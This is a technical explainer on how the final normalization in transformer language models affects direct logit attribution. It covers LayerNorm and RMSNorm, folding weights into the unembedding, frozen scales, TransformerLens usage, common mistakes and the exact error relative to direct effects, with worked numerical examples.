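# The final normalization before the unembedding and its effect on direct logit attribution

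## How the final normalization turns the residual stream into logits

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, Llama and most other language models, predicts the next word by building up a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It rescales this vector to a standard size, a step called the final normalization, then multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every word it could produce. Direct logit attribution, a technique for studying how trained networks arrive at their outputs, divides one of these scores among the parts of the network that built the vector. This division would be simple arithmetic without the rescaling, which makes each part's share depend on a scaling factor that all the parts determine together.

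### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and on which much of this research runs, has 50,257 of them. At each position in a text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a real number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

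$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Adding the same number $k$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^k$ appears in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes how confident the model is in its top token, but not which token that is. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding ten to both logits keeps those probabilities the same, but doubling the logits to 4 and 0 changes them to 98% and 2%, and halving the logits to 1 and 0 changes them to 73% and 27%.

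Since a common shift drops out, a single logit is hard to interpret: it can go up while the token's probability goes down, if the other logits go up by more. Researchers therefore often work with the logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of another, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have". The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which is ln(22) ≈ 3.1.

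### The residual stream

Each token position has its own vector, with 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. It starts out as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token (GPT-2 also adds one that stands for the position). Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, work on each position separately. Each layer in turn reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

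The sum also splits more finely than by layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and its output is exactly the sum of what the heads write. An MLP layer's output is likewise a sum over its neurons, each contributing a fixed vector times its activation. So the residual stream $r$ after the last layer is

$$r = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

where each $c_i$ is the output of one component: an embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer or, at the finest grain, a single neuron. (Constant bias vectors that the layers add count as terms too.) GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, hence 144 heads writing into the stream at every position.

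The last step is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that holds one vector $w_t$ for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalized residual stream. If the unembedding were applied directly to $r$, each component would contribute $w_t \cdot c_i$ to the logit, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues write the logits this way, as do Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Both equations omit the normalization between the residual stream and the unembedding.

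### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make networks train faster. Applied to a residual stream vector $r$ with $d$ entries, and in the form that Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, use, it reads

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(r_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

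LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, called the scale. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors of $d$ learned weights that are the same for every input, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The constant $\epsilon$, typically about 0.00001, keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero when the entries are nearly equal.

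Three years later Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries instead:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j^2 + \epsilon}$$

The RMSNorm formula in "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" has no $\epsilon$, but implementations add it. When a vector's mean is zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm divide it by the same number. In the paper's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm.

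The original 2017 transformer normalized the residual stream itself after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traced a training problem to this choice. Gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to begin very low and rise slowly. The remedy was to move the normalization into the branch, so that each layer normalizes only the copy of the stream that it reads. In this design, called pre-norm, the stream remains a plain sum from the embedding to the last layer, and nothing limits the size of that sum. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out that it usually has a high variance by the end because it has accumulated the output of every block. Pre-norm models therefore apply one more normalization after the last layer, the final normalization, which *A Survey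 of Transformers* (2021) describes as a control on the magnitude of the final outputs.

Pre-norm makes attribution by component practical, because in a post-norm model every later layer rescales an early head's output again. Some recent models, such as OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, apply an RMSNorm to each attention and MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, so a component's contribution is its output after that norm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a head-by-head reconstruction that skipped this step gave 3.05 where an exact one gives 1, and including the step gave 0.9999. For Llama-3.1, an ordinary pre-norm model, the reconstruction gave 1.0008 with no correction.

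### Direction counts and length does not

One formula for the logit covers both kinds of normalization, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows:

$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot P r)}{\sigma(r)} + w_t \cdot \beta$$

For LayerNorm, $P$ is the fixed matrix that subtracts the mean. For RMSNorm, $P$ is the identity and $\beta$ is zero. The numerator is linear in the residual stream $r$, with the same weights for every input. Only the scale $\sigma(r)$ is nonlinear in $r$.

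Doubling the residual stream $r$ leaves every logit unchanged, apart from a tiny effect of the constant $\epsilon$. The numerator and the scale both double, so the fraction keeps its value, and the term with $\beta$ doesn't depend on $r$. Ba and colleagues proved this property for LayerNorm, and Zhang and Sennrich derive it for RMSNorm from the fact that the root mean square of $\alpha x$ is $\alpha$ times that of $x$ for positive $\alpha$ (a negative $\alpha$ flips the vector's direction). Because of $\epsilon$, the scale slightly less than doubles. If $v$ is the variance of the entries, it goes from $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$ to $2\sqrt{v + \epsilon/4}$. With $v = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the normalized vector grows by less than four parts in a million, and by even less when the stream is larger.

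Geometrically, the division moves every vector onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and the gain then stretches the sphere along its axes. The division keeps the direction of the residual stream but discards its length. Making the whole vector longer therefore doesn't raise the logit for "Mary"; the stream has to point more nearly along the vector for "Mary". Because the sphere has a fixed radius, every logit has an upper limit.

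*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) explains that with the final normalization in place, the loss has no gradient along the residual stream's own direction, because changing the stream's length doesn't change the predictions. If the normalization is removed without a substitute, the usual training loss rewards ever larger logits, which the paper calls logit chasing.

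### Why the components' logits do not add up

If the logits depend on direction alone, a component considered by itself has a definite set of logits: normalize its output, apply the unembedding, and read them off. These do not sum to the model's logits. A toy case with four dimensions shows why. Use RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1, ignore $\epsilon$, and let two components write

$$a = (4, 0, 0, 0), \qquad b = (0, 4, 4, 4)$$

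Suppose the residual stream is the sum of $a = (4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4, 4, 4)$, and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Mary" with the unembedding vector $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and "John" with $(0, 1, -1, 0)$. The final normalization divides the stream by its root mean square. The root mean square of $a$ is 2, so $a$ alone would give "Mary" a logit of 4/2 = 2 and "John" a logit of 0. $b$ alone would give both tokens 0. The sum is $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, whose root mean square is 4, so the actual logit of "Mary" is 4/4 = 1, whereas adding the separate logits gives 2.

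The culprit is the denominator. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason why both normalizations are nonlinear: they divide by a quantity computed from their own input. In the toy case $b$ writes nothing towards "Mary" and nothing that separates the two names, yet adding it lowers the probability of "Mary" from 88% to 73%. All it did was enlarge the scale. With RMSNorm, a larger scale under an unchanged numerator shrinks all logits by the same factor, which is the multiplication that leaves the ranking alone and changes the confidence. (With LayerNorm the fixed term $w_t \cdot \beta$ escapes the shrinking, so there the ranking can shift too.)

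### What direct logit attribution is for, and where it came from

Researchers use direct logit attribution to find out which components pushed the model towards the token it predicted, and by how much. It needs only one run of the model and gives every head and MLP layer a score in logits. The alternative is to delete components one at a time and measure how the output changes, which requires a new computation for each component.

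Direct logit attribution descends from the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the unembedding to GPT-2's residual stream after each intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there. Early layers often gave nonsense, while later ones gave sensible guesses that settled towards the final answer. For a text ending in "an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". The post describes the model's predictions as a linear function of its final activations, and a later note specifies that these are the activations after layer norm. The linearity holds only for those activations. The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream at a given layer, without separating the terms that sum to it. A May 2021 update to the post linked to a notebook that examined the contributions of attention and MLP blocks separately,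 which is close to scoring individual components.

Later that year, Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra for small models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They expanded the network's equations to write the logits as a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to the output. The main text ignores layer normalization, but an appendix explains that all of LayerNorm except the division can be merged into neighbouring weights, and that the division acts as a "variable reweighting" of the paths that run through it. They also note that this makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare. However, paths that end at the same final normalization all have the same divisor, and this applies when components write directly to the logits.

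In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) showed how such scores could be used to study a trained model. They examined how GPT-2 small finds the missing name at the end of a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. By swapping in activations from sentences with other names, they found a few late heads with a strong direct effect on that difference, three that raised it and two that lowered it. To check that the first three copy names, they took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of a name and compared it with how strongly the head attended to that name. The correlation was above 0.81.

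Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these dot products are "not appropriately scaled", because GPT-2 has a layer norm before the unembedding. They report that more careful approximations were complicated and produced similar correlations. That is reassuring for their claim, but a correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores, so it can't show whether a head that scores 2 adds 2 to the logit.

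Later practice restores the missing division by taking the scale from the model's actual run and treating it as a constant. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this when it traces a vision-language model's answer back to parts of an image. In the toy case the recorded scale is 4, so $a$ scores 1 for "Mary" and $b$ scores 0, and the scores add up to the logit exactly. But deleting $b$ lowers the scale from 4 to 2, which raises the logit of "Mary" from 1 to 2 even though $b$ scored 0. Deleting $a$ lowers the logit by exactly 1, which happens to match its score. Because the scale depends on the same components whose scores it divides, a component's score does not always match the effect of deleting it.

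## Computing the attribution: folding the fixed weights and freezing the scale

A component's score is a dot product divided by the normalization scale. One vector in the dot product depends only on the model's weights, so a researcher can compute it once for each vocabulary token and reuse it for every text. The other vector, which is the component's output, and the scale both come from running the model on a particular text.

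### Folding the fixed weights into the unembedding

The starting point is the earlier formula for the logit of token $t$:

$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot P r)}{\sigma(r)} + w_t \cdot \beta$$

Here the mean subtraction $P$ and the gain $\gamma$ act on the residual stream $r$. Folding moves them onto the unembedding vector $w_t$, using two identities. For any vectors $x$ and $y$, $x \cdot (\gamma \odot y) = (\gamma \odot x) \cdot y$, because both sides are the sum of $\gamma_j x_j y_j$. And $x \cdot (P y) = (P x) \cdot y$, because $P$ is a symmetric matrix (the identity minus a matrix whose entries all equal $1/d$). Applied in turn, they give

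$$w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot P r) = (\gamma \odot w_t) \cdot P r = P(\gamma \odot w_t) \cdot r$$

The vector $u_t = P(\gamma \odot w_t)$ is the readout direction of token $t$, and the logit becomes

$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} + w_t \cdot \beta$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* derives the readout direction this way and applies it to 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Every step is an equality, so folding changes the logits only by rounding error.

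The order of the two operations matters. Suppose $\gamma = (2, 1)$ and $w_t = (1, 1)$. Multiplying by the gain first gives $(2, 1)$, and subtracting the mean of 1.5 gives $u_t = (0.5, -0.5)$. For a residual stream of $(3, 1)$, the numerator is then $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, which matches the unfolded calculation. Subtracting the mean first would turn $w_t$ into zero, making the numerator zero for every residual stream.

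With LayerNorm, the entries of every readout direction sum to zero, so a component that adds the same amount to every entry of the stream gets an attribution of zero. This is correct because the final normalization removes that amount. RMSNorm has no mean subtraction and no bias, so $u_t$ is $\gamma \odot w_t$ and the term $w_t \cdot \beta$ disappears.

The division by $\sigma(r)$ can't be folded into the unembedding. Folding changes a fixed matrix, and doubling the input to a fixed matrix doubles its output. But doubling $r$ leaves $r/\sigma(r)$ unchanged, so no fixed matrix can compute it. The scale also varies across positions and texts, while the unembedding is the same for all of them.

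Take a model that uses RMSNorm and has a residual stream of only two entries. Two components write to it:

$$a = (3, 0), \qquad b = (0, 4), \qquad r = a + b = (3, 4)$$

The length $|r|$ of the stream is 5, and its root mean square is $5/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.54$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with readout directions $(10/\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(8/\sqrt{2}, 0)$. The factors of $\sqrt{2}$ cancel, which leaves

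$$z_A = \frac{10\, r_1}{|r|} = 6, \qquad z_B = \frac{8\, r_1}{|r|} = 4.8$$

Both tokens read only the first entry of the stream, and $b$ writes only to the second.

### Choosing what to attribute

We can divide any fixed weighted sum of logits among the components, because the readout directions combine with the same weights. This doesn't work for probabilities or log probabilities, because the softmax mixes all the logits nonlinearly.

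The simplest target is the logit of one token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) used it to study why a model often gives an answer that the prompt forbids, such as "Paris" for the capital of France after an instruction not to use that word. From 2,500 prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, Rana looked at those where the model would give the forbidden word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. The last MLP layer added an average of 12.4 to the word's logit when the model broke the rule and 9.7 when it obeyed. The last attention layer subtracted 0.8 when the model broke the rule and 1.2 when it obeyed.

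These numbers show a difference between the two groups, but not how much of the 12.4 favours "Paris" over other answers and how much is a shift shared by every logit, which has no effect on the output. The same problem appears in the two-entry model. Component $a$ contributes all 6 logits of A but also all 4.8 logits of B, so only 1.2 of the 6, or a fifth, helps to choose between them.

A logit difference removes the shared part. Its readout direction is $u_A - u_B$, which in the example is $(2/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, so $a$ scores 1.2 and $b$ scores 0. This target suits a question with a natural alternative, such as which of two names completes a sentence. However, the result depends on the alternative chosen. A head that promotes both names about equally over the rest of the vocabulary would score near zero, although it may be the reason the model predicts a name at all.

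When no single alternative stands out, a researcher can subtract the mean logit of the whole vocabulary. The readout direction is then $u_t$ minus the average of all readout directions. This centred logit has a meaning in terms of probabilities:

$$z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_s z_s = \log p_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_s \log p_s$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens. The equation holds because each log probability is the logit minus the same constant, which cancels. In the two-token example the mean logit is 5.4, so the centred logit of A is 0.6, all of it from $a$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses a close relative for image classifiers, the logit of one class minus the mean over all the others. With $n$ classes this is exactly $n/(n-1)$ times the centred logit, which for 1,000 classes is a difference of a tenth of a percent.

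The mean gives every token the same weight, however unlikely it is. With a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's, it mostly reflects tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. A component that lowers the logits of thousands of these tokens gets a positive score for "Mary", even if it does nothing to separate "Mary" from "John". Centring removes a shift that all tokens share, but the resulting score still combines useful contrasts with useless ones.

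A word can also consist of several tokens, as many names of capitals do. Rana attributed the logit of the first token, and got similar results when repeating the main comparisons on the 1,071 prompts whose target was a single token in its preferred spelling.

### Recording the scale and computing the scores

The scale belongs to one position in one text. To explain why "Mary" comes after "John gave a drink to", a researcher needs the residual stream at "to" and the scale recorded there, including $\epsilon$. The components' outputs have to come from the same position of the same run. The score of component $i$ for token $t$ is

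$$s_i(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma(r)}$$

In the example, $a$ scores $(10/\sqrt{2}) \times 3 \div (5/\sqrt{2}) = 6$ for token A, and $b$ scores 0, although deleting $b$ would raise A's logit.

At a single position, all the components have the same divisor, so it doesn't affect their order or their shares of the total. The divisor matters when a researcher averages over texts. Suppose a second text gives $a = (6, 0)$ and $b = (0, 8)$, both twice as large as in the first text. The logits are the same, but the dot product of $a$ with the readout direction of A goes from 21.2 to 42.4, so an average of undivided dot products would give the second text twice the weight of the first. Dividing by each text's scale gives $a$ a score of 6 in both texts.

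### Checking that the scores add up

The components sum to $r$, so their scores and the bias term must sum to the logit:

$$\sum_i s_i(t) + w_t \cdot \beta = z_t$$

This equality is exact for the run that produced the scale, because the frozen scale is the number the model divided by in that run. People often call the frozen scale an approximation, which is true only when someone uses the scores to predict the result of a different run, such as one without a certain head.

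The check passes only if the list of components is complete. For GPT-2 small, this means all the heads and MLP layers, the token embedding, the position embedding and the constant bias vectors that the attention layers add. The MLP layers also add bias vectors, but these need their own entry only if the list contains single neurons instead of whole layers. The bias vectors are the same for every text, but their scores vary because the final normalization divides them by a scale that depends on the text. The normalization's own bias $\beta$ is added after the division, so its term $w_t \cdot \beta$ is constant for each token. Some models or libraries also add a bias for each token after the unembedding. In a logit difference, each of these terms becomes a difference too, such as $(w_A - w_B) \cdot \beta$.

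Rana ran this check with every experiment. Qwen2.5's final normalization is an RMSNorm, so the sum was the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. The checks used 32-bit numbers, while the main experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with much coarser rounding. In bfloat16, the same prompt gave different next-token probabilities depending on the batch it was in, typically by 0.003 but in one case by 0.18. A mismatch found in 16-bit arithmetic may therefore be noise, and repeating the check at higher precision shows whether it is.

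Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, report a looser match. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, depending on the examples in the prompt, and scored each layer's contribution to the correct answer. Their formula has the gain and the frozen scale, and they describe the scores as approximately reconstructing the logit. But freezing the scale can't be what makes the match approximate. Their models use LayerNorm, and the formula omits the mean subtraction and the bias, which leaves a gap of

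$$z_t - \sum_i s_i(t) = w_t \cdot \beta - \frac{\mu(r)}{\sigma(r)} \sum_j \gamma_j w_{t,j}$$

where $\mu(r)$ is the mean of the stream's entries and $w_{t,j}$ is entry $j$ of the unembedding vector. Putting both terms back would make the sum exact. The gap probably does little harm to their main finding, that training on one task before the other leads the model to solve the tasks with different layers, because they also tested it by intervention. In models trained this way, replacing the second attention layer's output with its average cut accuracy on the copy-first task to 2.06% and left the copy-last task at 99.1%.

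The check should use a raw logit, even if the analysis is about a logit difference, because a term missing from both logits can cancel in the difference. The check can't detect every error. Scores computed for the wrong token still sum to that token's logit, and swapping the labels of two heads leaves the sum unchanged.

### The same steps in TransformerLens

Many researchers use the open-source Python library TransformerLens for this arithmetic. Its code for recorded activations, in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), shows how each step works.

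The library folds the weights when it loads a model. The option `fold_ln`, which is on by default, multiplies the gain into the unembedding and moves the normalization's bias into a separate vector, `b_U`, with one number per token. Another default option, `center_unembed`, subtracts the mean unembedding vector from each token's unembedding vector. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts the logits so that their mean is zero at every position. The attribution of a single logit in such a model is therefore an attribution of the centred logit, and the scores won't sum to the original model's logit.

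The function `logit_attrs` computes the scores from a stack of component outputs and a token. It looks up the token's unembedding vector and passes the stack to `apply_ln_to_stack`, which subtracts each component's mean if the model uses LayerNorm, skips that step for RMSNorm, and divides everything by the scale recorded at the final normalization. `logit_attrs` then takes the dot product of each scaled component with the unembedding vector. If the user also supplies a token through `incorrect_tokens`, the result is a logit difference. The documentation calls the choice of these tokens "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

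Neither function multiplies by the gain. The scores are right only if the gain is already folded into the unembedding, so a model loaded with `fold_ln=False` produces wrong scores without an error message. The functions also leave out `b_U`, so the scores can be checked by confirming that their sum plus the token's entry in `b_U` equals the logit.

Several functions produce the stack of components, each with different contents. `decompose_resid` returns the embeddings and the layers. It can also return only the attention layers or only the MLP layers, but then the scores can't add up to the total. `stack_head_results` returns the heads and, optionally, one more entry for the rest of the stream. `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns everything down to single neurons, plus an entry for the accumulated biases.

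At that level of detail memory becomes a problem. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, each of which writes a vector of 768 numbers, or about 28 million numbers for every position. TransformerLens can avoid storing them. Neuron $n$ writes a fixed vector $v_n$ times its activation $\alpha_n$, so with LayerNorm its score along a readout vector $p$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_n}{\sigma(r)} \left( v_n \cdot p - \bar{v}_n \sum_j p_j \right)$$

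where $\bar{v}_n$ is the mean of the entries of $v_n$. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so the library computes one number per neuron and multiplies it by the activation. For RMSNorm the term with $\bar{v}_n$ drops out.

### Common mistakes

The sum of the scores exposes most errors, and the way it fails often points to the cause.

If the scale comes from the wrong layer or position, all the scores are off by the same factor. The components keep their order, so the result can look reasonable until someone compares the total with the logit. In TransformerLens, `apply_ln_to_stack` takes a layer number, and any number other than the last selects the scale of an earlier normalization. A position error is harder to see. The library stores one scale for each prompt and position. If a user slices the component outputs to the last position but doesn't apply the same slice to the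 scale through `pos_slice`, the arrays still fit together when there is only one prompt. The result then has one column for each position's scale, and only the last column is correct.

The library's own documentation contains a related error. In an example meant to find which component of a small model contributes most to " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the", the printed answer is the fourth attention layer. But the code searches the scores, a table of ten components by seven positions, as one long list. It finds the maximum at index 5, which is the embedding at the sixth position, then looks up entry 5 in the list of ten component names, which is the fourth attention layer. The position is also wrong, since the prediction of " road" comes from the seventh. Summing the scores would not reveal the error, because the scores themselves are correct.

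Dividing each component by its own scale is a worse error, because it also changes the order of the components. It rescales every output to the same size, so a head that writes very little to the stream counts as much as one that writes most of it. In the two-entry example, $a$ would score 10 instead of 6. TransformerLens has a setting for this, `recompute_ln`, and turns it on when a user applies the final normalization to the accumulated stream after each layer. That is right for the logit lens, which decodes whole residual streams, but the scores of single components should all use the one recorded scale.

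Missing biases leave a gap in the total. If the missing term is $w_t \cdot \beta$, the gap is the same for a given token in every text. If it is a bias vector in the residual stream, the gap varies with the scale. Running the check on two or three texts usually shows which is missing.

A researcher who multiplies the gain into an unembedding that already contains it folds the gain twice. Each entry of the gain is then squared, so an entry of 3 acts like 9 and an entry of 0.5 like 0.25. Subtracting the mean twice does no harm, because the mean is zero after the first subtraction. Double folding of the gain has no effect in a toy model whose gains all equal 1, so such a model is a poor test of the code.

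Applying the entire normalization twice is a similar mistake. In the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana did this in the logit lens at the last layer. In the second version, Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran all the experiments. The mistake can happen when someone takes the last entry from the list of hidden states that the Hugging Face library returns. For many models, including Qwen2.5, that entry has already gone through the final normalization, while the others have not. Rana now checks for every prompt that the logit lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output.

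### Models with extra normalizations or capped logits

The procedure so far assumes that a layer's output is added directly to the residual stream. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, the output first passes through another normalization, a placement that *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) calls Output-Norm. Gemma 2 also normalizes each block's input.

For whole layers this changes nothing, as long as the recorded output is the one that the model adds to the stream. Single heads need more care. An attention layer adds up its heads before the output normalization, so the heads have a shared divisor of their own. If head $h$ produces $o_h$, and the output normalization has gain $\gamma_\ell$ and recorded scale $\sigma_\ell$, then with RMSNorm the head's contribution to the stream is $\gamma_\ell \odot o_h / \sigma_\ell$ and its score is

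$$s_h(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot (\gamma_\ell \odot o_h)}{\sigma_\ell \, \sigma(r)}$$

This score depends on two frozen scales, one computed from the combined output of the heads in that layer and the other from the entire residual stream. A single neuron's score also depends on two scales, the first computed from the output of its MLP layer. TransformerLens computes head outputs by multiplying each head's activations by its output matrix, without applying the output normalization, so for a model like Gemma 2 the user has to apply it separately. Skipping this step causes the failed reconstruction that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reported for OLMo.

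Gemma models store the gain minus one and add the one back at runtime. Code that multiplies the stored numbers into the unembedding without first adding one gives wrong readout directions.

Gemma 2 also limits the size of its logits. After the unembedding it replaces each logit $z$ with

$$\tilde{z} = k \tanh(z / k), \qquad k = 30$$

which leaves small logits almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 30. This function is nonlinear, so the components' scores add up to the logit before the cap. The cap never changes the order of the tokens, and for the question of which token comes out on top the uncapped logit is a reasonable target. Differences are another matter. If two uncapped logits are 20 and 15, the capped ones are about 17.5 and 13.9, and the difference shrinks from 5 to 3.6. In terms of odds, this is the gap between 148 to 1 and 37 to 1, and the model's actual probabilities follow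 the second figure. Scores for an uncapped difference therefore overstate how far the components moved the odds.

Centring also changes the predictions of a model that caps its logits. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector from the weights shifts every logit by the same amount before the cap, but such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged only if it happens after the cap. A researcher can still use the centred, uncapped logit as a target, but it no longer equals a difference of log probabilities.

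### Freezing the scale by stopping the gradient

Researchers freeze scales at other points of the network too. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. They broke each layer's output down into learned features and traced logits back through the layers to the features responsible. To make the contributions additive, they treated each LayerNorm as approximately linear and each attention pattern as constant. Researchers do much the same in attribution graphs, a 2025 method that maps the steps between a prompt and a language model's output. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of all the normalizations, so that for a given prompt the features act on each other linearly.

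*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses a frozen scale to predict the effect of a change to the residual stream. The paper describes an experiment that pushes the stream, at a point halfway through the model, in the direction that should promote a chosen word, then measures how the probabilities of other words change. Across 19 models, the predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70. The prediction also replaces all the later layers with linear approximations, so the result doesn't isolate the error from freezing the scale, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size.

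In software, the easiest way to freeze a scale is often to change how the program computes gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to the residual stream lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of the stream changes. Deep learning libraries have an operation, usually called detach or stop-gradient, that passes a number through unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Applied to the scale, it gives

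$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial r} = \frac{u_t}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial r} \cdot c_i = \frac{u_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma(r)} = s_i(t)$$

The gradient times a component's output equals that component's score. In the two-entry example, the gradient for token A is $(2, 0)$, which gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The weights don't need to be folded in separately, because the gradient already includes the gain and the mean subtraction. One backward pass gives the vector that scores every component at that position. If the gradient also flows through the scale, the scores also include each component's effect on the divisor.

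## The exact error that a frozen scale makes

In the two-entry model, component $b$ scores 0 for token A, but deleting it raises A's logit. An identity gives the size of this mismatch for any component, using only the target's value, the component's score, and the scale before and after the deletion.

### The direct effect of a component

Let $u$ be the readout direction of the target, which can be a logit, a centred logit or a logit difference. As a function of the final residual stream, the target is

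$$f(r) = \frac{u \cdot r}{\sigma(r)}$$

This leaves out the bias terms, which cancel in any comparison of two streams.

The direct effect of a component $c$ is the amount by which the target falls when $c$ is missing from the stream and the normalization uses the new scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = f(r) - f(r - c)$$

Baroni and colleagues use this definition to test direct logit attribution on GPT-2's attention heads. The direct effect is measured with all other components' outputs fixed at their values from the original run, while the total effect also includes changes in the outputs of later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how later layers make up for a deleted one, defines both. It also points out that only components at the position of the prediction can have a direct effect, since anything at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head.

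In the two-entry model the stream is $(3, 4)$ and the logit of A is $10\,r_1/|r| = 6$. Removing $b = (0, 4)$ leaves $(3, 0)$, which gives A a logit of 10, so the direct effect of $b$ is $6 - 10 = -4$. Removing $a = (3, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$ and a logit of 0, so the direct effect of $a$ is 6, the same as its score. The two direct effects sum to 2, although the logit is 6. Each removal starts from the full stream, and $a$ is worth 6 logits with $b$ present but 10 without it. (Scores averaged over every order of removal do sum to the logit.)

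Many experiments replace a component's output with its average, or with its output on another prompt, instead of deleting it. If the replacement is $c'$, the direct effect is $f(r) - f(r - c + c')$, and everything below holds with $c - c'$ in place of $c$. According to *The Hydra Effect*, the direct effect of a replacement differs from an unembedding-based score, up to centring, only by the replacement's contribution. That is exact only if the replacement leaves the scale unchanged.

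### The error is a product of two factors

Write $L = f(r)$ for the value of the target and $D = u \cdot c / \sigma(r)$ for the component's direct logit attribution. After the removal, the target is

$$f(r - c) = \frac{u \cdot r - u \cdot c}{\sigma(r - c)} = (L - D)\,\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r - c)}$$

Subtracting this from $L$ gives the direct effect, and subtracting $D$ as well gives the error:

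$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - D = (L - D)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r - c)}\right)$$

This equation is exact for components of any size and holds for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, with $\epsilon$ included in the scales. In a LayerNorm model, $L$ is the logit minus its bias terms.

The first factor, $L - D$, is the part of the target that the other components supply. A new scale changes the value of what remains in the stream, so there is no error if nothing that remains contributes to the target. In the example, $a$ has the right score because it supplies all 6 logits of A. The second factor measures how much the removal changes the scale. For $b$, the length of the stream falls from 5 to 3, so the error is $(6 - 0)(1 - 5/3) = -4$.

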